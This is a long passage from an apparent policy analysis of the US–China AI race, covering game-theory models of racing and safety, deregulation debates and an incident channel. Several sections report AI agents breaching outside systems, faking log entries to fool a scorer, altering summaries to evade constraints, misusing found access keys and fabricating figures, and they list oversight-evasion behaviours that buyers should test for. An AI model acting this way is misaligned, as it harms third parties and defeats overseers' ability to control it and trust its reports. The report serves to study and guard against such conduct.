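Still, nobody has shown that any of these agents wanted to harm a country, and the known damage is small. The worst cases happened during training or testing, with safeguards missing. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems while attempting ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software from the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

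The incidents are also rare relative to the amount of work agents do. OpenAI's review covers billions of training and evaluation runs. Even if each of the 100 or so organisations it notified had suffered 100 incidents, that would be fewer than one incident in every 100,000 runs. But a government that put agents in every department would soon have so many runs that even a low rate could produce incidents.

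OpenAI's figures on its safeguards also come from OpenAI itself, and it improved its monitoring already knowing what had happened. The improved monitoring should be good at detecting the same behavior again, but it may not detect new kinds as well.

A military customer might not want some of the missing safeguards. Wijk and colleagues think the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But a military hacking unit has little use for a model that refuses to hack, so it would want those classifiers off, as they were in the version that attacked Hugging Face. The Pentagon could and should keep the other safeguards, but it can't assume that the good behaviour of a public chatbot will carry over to a cyberweapon.

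Some of the failures look fixable. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. It also paused some of its training while it improved its controls. When another of its agents hacked a New South Wales government system in the autumn, real-time monitoring let the company notify the government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Medicare notification had taken almost three months, so detection has improved, although the agent still got in.

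### Can people still see what the agents are doing?

Monitoring works only if people, or the software they trust, can find out what an agent did and why. The Hugging Face investigators knew so much because the agents wrote down their reasoning openly. At least 20% of the agents examined were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% faked some entries, though apparently only as small experiments. They were trying to fool the scorer rather than human overseers. They didn't seem interested in hiding their reasoning, even though it revealed what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they note that OpenAI tries not to train models on this text, which may mean that the models never learned to adjust it for its readers.

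Counting on this to last would be unwise. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites reports that the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is even harder to audit and more prone to deception. These are a critic's allegations, not the findings of an inquiry. But OpenAI has itself described models that interfere with their own records. In September it published six new cases alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one, an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its work, so that it would disregard its normal constraints. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

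In a third case, a user simply asked a model for a company's earnings figures. The model searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made some up and attributed them to the source the user had asked for. An intelligence agency might forgive a model for misusing the keys, but figures invented this way could end up in a briefing for the president.

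People also can't read all the records. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had supplied about 5% of the attackers. They didn't catch it lying, but say they can't rule out that it did so unnoticed.

Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, has said the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed". He has more access to the evidence than most people who disagree with him, and his employer would gain from saying the opposite.

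### What a defence buyer would have to check

The Pentagon and Anthropic quarreled over who may give an AI system orders, while Pistillo and Stix are concerned with whether the system would carry them out. They start from two existing Pentagon standards. A system must be reliable, meaning it should "dependably do well what it is designed to do" and dependably avoid undesirable behavior. It must also be governable, meaning people can disengage it or switch it off if it misbehaves.

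They know of no test that can prove a frontier model reliable. A test can catch a model misbehaving, but a model that passes may simply not have met the situation in which it would misbehave. They therefore compare the process to a background check, in which investigators look for reasons to distrust someone and can never prove that he will be loyal. At a minimum, they want the buyer to check whether a model will:

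- disable the mechanisms that oversee it;
- try to copy itself elsewhere;
- underperform on purpose;
- sabotage a task or system;
- secretly report information to outsiders;
- cheat to get a better score;
- secretly gain access to restricted tools;
- lie about facts or about what it has done.

This list has held up well since it appeared in 2025. At the time, much of the evidence for it came from simulations in which models tried to sabotage their own shutdown or blackmail the people planning it. A year later, OpenAI's agents had cheated for a better score, gained access they weren't supposed to have and presented invented figures as fact, all outside any experiment designed to provoke such behaviour.

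Pistillo and Stix also recommend control evaluations, in which testers assume the model is misaligned and check whether the safeguards around it would hold. Testing would start in a controlled environment, then move to realistic, low-stakes work with unclassified information, and only gradually to anything more serious. If the model did something worrying, it would go back to the controlled environment. Agencies would have to decide beforehand what results they would accept, which makes it harder to excuse a bad result once everyone wants the product.

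Pistillo and Stix suggest enforcing this through Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic and three other developers were for prototypes, under flexible agreements that leave most terms open to negotiation, so it could make the larger contracts that follow conditional on passing the tests. Pistillo and Stix draw on the work of Apollo Research, which evaluates models for this sort of behaviour and might win business from such a rule, but their argument doesn't depend on who does the testing.

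A buyer's plan would also have to address two problems that the 2026 incidents exposed. The Hugging Face attack began in what OpenAI thought was a controlled environment, so a military that tests a capable hacking model has to assume the model may escape, and should probably keep the test away from its own networks. Testing one agent at a time would have missed much of what happened, because the agents did things together that probably none of them could have done alone. A department that plans to use 1,000 agents needs to test them in large groups.

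Test detection is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Stix expect future models to become better at recognising when they are being evaluated. The ExploitGym agents spent days reasoning about how their scorer worked and got it wrong, but a more capable model might get it right. Realistic trials would help, since real work gives a model fewer signs of a test, but the most important situation for a military is a war, which nobody can stage for a test.

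### What "our AI" can mean

When Kwon apologised in Sydney, he spoke for a company that owned the system, had trained it and could switch it off. "Our AI" can mean at least that much today. A government can know which company built a model and which courts can punish that company. Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach broke its laws. People who say "our dog bit the neighbour" use "our" in the same sense, accepting responsibility for the dog without claiming that it acted on their behalf.

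Politicians who talk about winning with American AI need the system to act for the United States when the stakes are high, including in situations its developers never foresaw. The incidents show that an American developer can build a system, give it clear limits and find out weeks later that it ignored them, though they don't show that American AI will turn against the United States.

A government could place a more modest kind of trust in a particular model, relying on it for a particular job, with limited permissions and with monitoring that skilled people have tried and failed to defeat. Air forces trust new aircraft in roughly this way, within the limits that test pilots have explored. This trust takes time to build, and a government would have to repeat much of the work for each new model. A country in a race will be most eager to use its newest model, which it has had the least time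 to test.

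## Does racing make AI less safe?

The last premise of the race argument is that slowing down for safety does more harm than good. Critics reply that a race makes everyone careless. That isn't obvious, since carelessness can also lose a race, as when an airline loses passengers because its planes crash. But the worst AI accidents might hurt careful companies and countries as badly as the careless one. Several researchers have built simple mathematical models of this problem, and American politics since 2024 offers some evidence of how fear of China affects safety rules.

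### Leads and hostility

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

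A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins with a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. The other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which leaves it with two options:

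- If it cuts its safety and wins, its payoff is about *s* − Δ, the chance that its AI works.
- If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that outcome is worth to the loser.

Cutting corners brings no benefit as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without the algebra.

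With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.4. Doubling the lead to 0.4 while leaving the enmity at 1 has the same effect.

People who want the United States to stay well ahead can therefore cite this result, and so can people who want it to have better relations with China. But a single policy can affect both the lead and the enmity. Suppose chip controls raise the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. Safety then falls slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. If enmity rises only to 0.6, safety improves to 0.5. Someone who defends the controls on safety grounds needs to show that they increase the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity.

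The model's teams are safer when they know less about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities could each be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% if they know each other's capabilities and 50% if they don't know even their own. With five teams that know each other's capabilities, it is 83%. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to knowing nobody's capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with most new models, so each has a fair idea of how close the others are.

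The number of teams matters for the argument about China because OpenAI's closest rivals include Anthropic and Google. If OpenAI were only two months ahead of another American company, a two-year American lead over China would do little to make it careful. The national lead helps only if something stops the American companies from racing one another.

The authors assume that a team always gains speed by giving up safety, so they can't use the model to prove that it does. Safety work sometimes makes a product better. For example, training with human feedback made chatbots less likely to produce harmful answers and much more useful. In such cases a company has a commercial reason to do the safety work, no matter who is behind it in the race. The model applies best to precautions that customers never see, such as delaying a training run until the monitoring is ready.

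### Two kinds of dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a side that expects the other to hold back will hold back too.

A small change in the payoffs can turn one into the other. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3.

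Now suppose that whenever either country races, there is a 15% chance of an accident that lowers each country's payoff by 10. On average, this reduces each country's payoff by 1.5.

| What the countries do | Payoffs to A and B without accidents | Payoffs to A and B with accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A races | 4, 1 | 2.5, −0.5 |
| Only B races | 1, 4 | −0.5, 2.5 |
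| Both race | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back too and only 2.5 by racing. Mutual restraint has become stable, because neither country gains by abandoning it alone. But mutual racing is still stable too, because if B races, A gets 0.5 by racing and −0.5 by holding back.

A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. With these payoffs, A should hold back if that probability is above 1 divided by the average accident cost. At a cost of 1.5, A has to be more than 67% sure that B will hold back, and at a cost of 3, more than 33% sure. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs required only 11%. So knowing that the two countries face a trust dilemma isn't enough to tell how much trust they need, and with some payoffs they need a great deal.

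*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the choice more generally. Two countries that develop AGI at the same pace each have a 50% chance of being first. If one accelerates and the other doesn't, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. Accelerating alone therefore adds 0.5 − *x* to a country's chance of being first. The expected gain from racing alone is this increase multiplied by the difference between the payoffs for coming first and second. If the gain is larger than the loss that acceleration imposes on everyone, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what the report calls a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

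Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 30% chance of coming first against one that races. Racing against a careful country then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, a gain of 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If the loss that both countries suffer when either one races is 1, both race. If it is 2, both may hold back, but only if each is more than 80% sure that the other will. If it is 4, each needs to be only more than 40% sure.

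Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. Countries can sustain restraint more easily if being careful earns them a lot in the meantime and AGI seems far off. This is discouraging because the fastest company now tends to win customers, and the prize for coming first matters more as AGI gets closer.

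They assume that governments decide how fast their countries develop AI, which restates the third premise of the race argument. But the American government has struggled to control even the terms on which Anthropic sells it a model. They also assume that both countries see the same risks. If Washington puts the harm from an accident at 4 and Beijing puts it at 1, American restraint won't make China hold back.

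### When one country is ahead

The two countries in the RAND report are equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one country be ahead and ask when each would rather pause work on superintelligence. A country that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a country that pauses accepts none. A safe win is worth 1. The important number is the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, which they measure on the same scale and allow to be much greater than 1.

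Consider two equal countries in a winner-takes-all contest, both fairly confident that superintelligence is possible. According to the formulas, both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause only if it expected the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other is racing. The first threshold drops to 0.8 if the loser of a safe race still gets 30% of what the winner gets, so promising to share the benefits makes restraint easier, as less hostility does in Armstrong's model.

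A lead has more complicated effects. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, and losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader does best to pause, even if the follower races. The follower does best to race, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The paper calls this outcome "subversion". The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. The lead does reduce the risk in this case, as its advocates say it will, but the leader gives up some of its chance of winning, and an American government would have to accept that voluntarily.

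In this example, the follower would also pause if it thought losing control would be more than about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. A leader that could convince its rival that losing control would be that bad would have less to fear from pausing.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking loss of control more seriously. They cite safety summits, new government institutes for testing AI, and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers share safety test results. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Public opinion is better evidence for them, since 64% of Americans said in a poll that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns for such a ban, and two of the paper's seven authors work there. Their mathematics doesn't depend on this,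 but the 15% risk depends on their reading of expert surveys covering a wide range of bad outcomes.

### Would a worse disaster stop the race?

In the models so far, countries are more willing to hold back if an accident would be worse. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this stops being true once a race is under way. The table above shows his reasoning. If B is already racing, A suffers the accident cost whether or not it races, so the cost doesn't affect A's decision, and A races however bad the accident would be. Tan describes a "suicide region", the set of conditions under which rational competitors deploy an AI even though they expect the result to be bad for them. This region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

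Tan says that his model and the RAND report's apply at different times. The RAND model describes countries that can still choose whether to start a race, while his describes countries that already take their rival's acceleration for granted. He expects even "warning shots" (disasters that fall short of ending civilisation) to make no difference.

This depends on two strong assumptions. Tan assumes that the second country's payoff is roughly zero, so coming second is almost as bad as ruin, and that holding back does nothing to reduce the danger. If two reckless programmes are more dangerous than one, the accident cost no longer cancels out when a country compares racing with holding back. In the same table, suppose that cost is 1.5 when one country races and 3 when both do. If B races, A now gets −0.5 by holding back and −1 by joining in, so A should hold back whatever B does. Abraham and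 colleagues say this possibility would change their results too. Nobody knows which assumption about the danger is closer to the truth, and the answer determines whether either side could leave the race.

Tan proposes two remedies. Whoever deploys an unsafe AI would pay for the harm, and the winner's prize would be shared. Liability puts a cost on the responsible developer alone, so that cost doesn't cancel out. It can't punish anyone after an extinction, but Tan argues that the same failures cause small and large disasters, so a company afraid of paying for a small one would also be less likely to cause a large one.

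*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts with a game in which both countries choose to sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The possibility of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. But when Root adds shared dangers that accumulate over time, cooperation can become possible. He and Tan disagree about whether shared danger can restrain a race, mostly because they model that danger differently.

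### China as an argument against safety rules

Even a country in no danger of losing to China might skip precautions if its politicians believed that every safety rule helped China. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

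Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objection in the veto message was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were being used for something risky, so the veto doesn't show that the China argument worked.

The same argument has sometimes failed to stop safety rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That September Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York followed with the RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

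The companies still make this argument. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that has raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A fund that large can make legislators cautious without winning a vote on any bill, and this influence is hard to detect.

American talk of a race may also weaken safety advocates in China. The researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is one person's remark, but American officials find it difficult to propose a rule that might help the other side, and Chinese officials probably do too.

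### The postponed executive order

On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Developers would have voluntarily given the government their most capable models between 14 and 90 days before release, so that agencies could look for dangers to critical infrastructure and national-security systems, according to press reports collected in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Lawfare reported that the White House called off the signing about three hours before it was due to start. Trump explained that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

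Trump may have had other reasons. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) describes a lobbying campaign against the order. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites several people who said that a number of chief executives couldn't make the ceremony. These accounts are compatible, since lobbyists who wanted Trump to drop the order would naturally have talked to him about China.

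Twelve days later, Trump issued an order after all. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The longest review period had apparently shrunk from 90 days to 30. The China argument may have contributed to that cut, but the administration still introduced a new safety review, despite having promised to remove regulation.

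National-security worries had also prompted the order in the first place. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) recounts that in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials who see AI as a security matter may therefore want more testing if they are thinking about what the technology could do, or less if they are thinking about who might overtake them.

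None of these cases shows what would have happened if nobody had mentioned China. A survey experiment could isolate part of the effect. Researchers would describe the same safety rule to two random groups, tell only one of them that Chinese companies would not have to follow it, and compare support for it between the groups. But voters' reactions to a sentence in a survey may differ from those of a president who hears the argument for years from people he knows.

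### Does regulation lose the race?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the practice of giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he doesn't dispute that AI creates real security problems. He asks whether deregulation solves them, and argues that it would do so only if three things were true:

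- The speed a country gains has to produce a lasting lead.
- Regulation has to slow innovation down considerably.
- Moving faster without safeguards has to make the country safer overall.

He thinks all three are false. Against the first, he cites a measure on which the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Against the second, he cites a review of research on environmental regulation, which found that it generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. He answers the third by arguing that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation now, to biological weapons within a few years, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control.

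Abiri's point about the lead is his most persuasive, though measures of the lead miss unreleased models. But it also creates a problem for him, because if Chinese companies can match an American model within months, an American rule that stops models from helping to make biological weapons will protect people for only those months, unless China has a similar rule. Abiri could reply that a few months are worth having if governments use them to prepare defences, but that is a smaller benefit than he usually claims for regulation.

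The comparison with environmental law is weaker. A car maker that has to reduce emissions can sell the cleaner car, but a company that delays a training run to improve its monitoring has nothing new to sell. Abiri also makes his opponents sound more extreme than some of them are. He quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry as it takes off, but someone can agree with that warning and still support a particular safety test.

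The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides said how long a given rule delays a company. The June order asks for a review of at most 30 days. The review delays a model's release but doesn't stop the company from training the next one, so the United States loses some sales and very little capability. A rule that halted training for 30 days would slow the country more, and could use up a sixth of a six-month lead over China. Chinese companies have to wait for officials too, although China's security assessments are largely about political content and may do little to prevent loss of control.

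### Promises and pauses

Companies set many of their own safety rules and can change them without a legislature's approval. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for the models it was building. It rewrote that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is close to the 2013 prediction by Armstrong and colleagues that a leader would be only as safe as its lead allowed. The company reasons that if it stops while an equally capable and less careful rival carries on, it may lose its influence without making the world any safer. But if every company in a close race reasons this way, none will pause, and in the models, corner-cutting is worst when the race is close. The competitor also need not be Chinese, so the new policy is better evidence of the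 effects of competition in general than of the race with China.

Resignations at AI laboratories also suggest that commercial pressure affects safety work. Tan notes that several prominent safety researchers left in 2024, including members of an OpenAI team that worked on controlling superintelligence. They complained that release schedules were taking precedence over safety. Because they resigned in protest, they weren't neutral witnesses, but they had seen the laboratories make these decisions.

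The best evidence on the other side comes from the summer of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, said that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI went further in September, announcing that it was pausing all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models were given tools. Reuters reported that month that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority.

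On a simple reading of the models, a company in a close race wouldn't do any of this. Tan's prediction that warning shots will have no effect also looks too strong, at least for companies. But the first pauses were short and covered only part of the companies' work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the big training run. The incidents also did serious harm to the companies that caused them. OpenAI had attacked another business and faced investigations, lawsuits and the loss of customers' trust. Tan argues that a company will slow down to avoid harm to itself, so the pauses may show that something like liability works. We don't know whether a company would stop for a danger that it shared equally with its competitors.

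Dario Amodei of Anthropic tried to address that problem in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they increase their models' capabilities, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

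A company can carry out the first step alone because letting evaluators in slows it only a little. The second step would change the race. If the American companies slowed down together, none of them would lose ground to another, and only foreign competitors would gain. Amodei wants to keep the lead over China, so the size of that lead would limit how far they could slow down. His company had decided in February what it would do without a lead of its own, and in September he was asking the American companies to use their shared lead over China to slow down together.

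Such an agreement is fragile if any large developer can stay out. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. The government could make the limit binding on everyone, but Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump rejected the idea because he sees AI leadership as central to the competition with China. He and his allies dismissed the executives' worries as exaggerated or self-serving.

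They had some grounds for suspicion, because a limit on the pace of development benefits whoever is already ahead. A smaller company might reasonably ask why it should slow down to protect Anthropic's position. Such a company would be easier to persuade if the limit applied only to the most capable models, so that companies further behind could keep catching up. But this would shrink the leaders' advantage over one another, which allows a leader to be careful in Armstrong's model.

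## Can the two rivals cooperate on safety while they compete?

On Monday 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued its rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced American chips abroad. That Thursday, Trump and Xi discussed the safety risks of AI in Shenzhen, and on Friday Trump and his Treasury Secretary announced that the two presidents had reached agreements on AI. The two governments can evidently compete over AI and discuss its dangers in the same week. So far they have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about accidents. Neither has accepted a limit on the AI it builds, partly because neither could easily check that the other was obeying one.

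### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The talks began under Joe Biden, who met Xi in Woodside, California, in 2023. The two presidents authorised their officials to discuss the dangers of AI, and the officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

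In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Volný's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Los Angeles Times describes a broader agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A ban that broad would also cover software that sorts radar data for a general, which a rule about the final decision would not.

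Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and that they "didn't seem particularly interested". That changed in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American officials said they had quietly explored an emergency channel for AI, though one said its form was "yet to be determined".

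In September, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Economic officials from both countries had first met in New York, where they discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, wrote that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, although Biden's officials had tried one in Geneva.

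Trump was still playing down the subject just before Xi arrived in Washington. He wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi didn't sound as if he shared that position when he said at the White House that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, and that they should work together to prevent its misuse (Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026)).

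Both governments then published the results in nearly identical words. The White House fact sheet and the Chinese list both include a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese list. CBS News reported that both governments also said their armed forces would speed up work on crisis communications.

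The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November match much less well.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Agreed, next exchange by November | Agreed, next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| The term "super intelligence" (September) | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
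| Military decisions (November) | A human must always be involved | No mention |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI (November) | Agreed, with no details | No mention, but a call for more coordination on safety risks |

Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes China's polite sentence about the term, which came from its foreign ministry. The evidence for the military agreement is what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November. No written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced the guardrails the same day, saying the technology "may be too super", but as WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) points out, nobody has explained what the guardrails would be.

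Bessent may have reported a private promise that Beijing preferred not to publish. Or he may have made Xi's general statement, that AI should always remain under human control, more specific than Xi intended. Bessent's account is also unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who approved a campaign and then let machines choose every target would satisfy only the second statement.

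Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, worries that without defined limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations. He notes that China's army wants AI so that it can act faster than its enemies. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be difficult even with good will, because an inspector who sees an officer press a button can't tell whether he thought about it first. Neither army will let the other's inspectors into its command posts, either.

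The next test is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States had hollowed out the summit's agenda and treated it as a setting for that meeting. AI will have to share the meeting's time with tariff cuts and the future of the two countries' trade truce. It would be useful for the presidents to say whether their officials have held the round of the AI dialogue promised for November, which Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention.

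### How an incident channel would work

Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to concentrate on incidents that do major physical or economic damage. His example is a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its computers by accident (VOA). Suppose an American company is testing a group of agents, and one of them looks for medical data to help it answer a test question. It breaks into a hospital in Chengdu and wipes the patient records while covering its tracks. Surgeons cancel operations and ambulances go elsewhere. The hospital knows only that somebody using American servers has attacked it.

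The US government can't warn Beijing about an attack it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, therefore says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell Australia after it learned of the Medicare breach, a delay that would be too long for the patients in Chengdu.

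The United States has only part of such a system. California requires large developers to report serious incidents, but to the state, not the federal government. At the federal level, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September. On 3 December they set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each is to hire an outside auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". Such controls might help the company notice what its agent had done in Chengdu, but none of the milestones the White House announced would require it to tell the government. China would need a reporting system too, and a Chinese company might be even more nervous about admitting an incident.

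The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would catch the Chengdu agent early, perhaps before it wiped anything, but judging by OpenAI's record it would also catch many trivial cases. Officials who receive warnings every few days about something like a statistics portal will soon stop reading them carefully. If the governments waited for serious harm, they would send few warnings, and the hospital would already be down when one arrived. A sensible compromise would be to report immediately when an agent gets into a hospital, a power grid or a military network, whether or not it has done damage, and to send a monthly list of minor cases.

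Triolo also expects each side to need dedicated technical staff to answer calls from the other, either in its existing AI safety institutes or in a new body. A diplomat could report that a hospital was under attack, but the hospital's engineers would want to know whether the agent was still running and which accounts it had stolen. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says communication should quickly reach the two presidents if an incident affects nuclear command systems.

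Triolo adds that the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. Most of what the Chengdu hospital needs is harmless to share, including the time of the attack, the addresses it came from and how to cut the agent off. The American company could leave out how it trained the model. But the hospital also needs to know which software flaw let the agent in. American intelligence agencies might be using the same flaw to spy on China, and Chinese hackers could use it against American hospitals that have not yet fixed it. One solution is to tell the software's maker first, so that it can send everyone a fix.

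Beijing may not believe the warning. Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks, and a government that had ordered an attack would have reason to call it an accident. It would be much less willing to tell the victim how to stop the attack. An early warning with instructions that work is therefore fairly good evidence of an accident, while an apology five days later is very weak evidence.

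### Traps and handicaps

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in a dialogue, which could help both governments understand the risks and build a little confidence.

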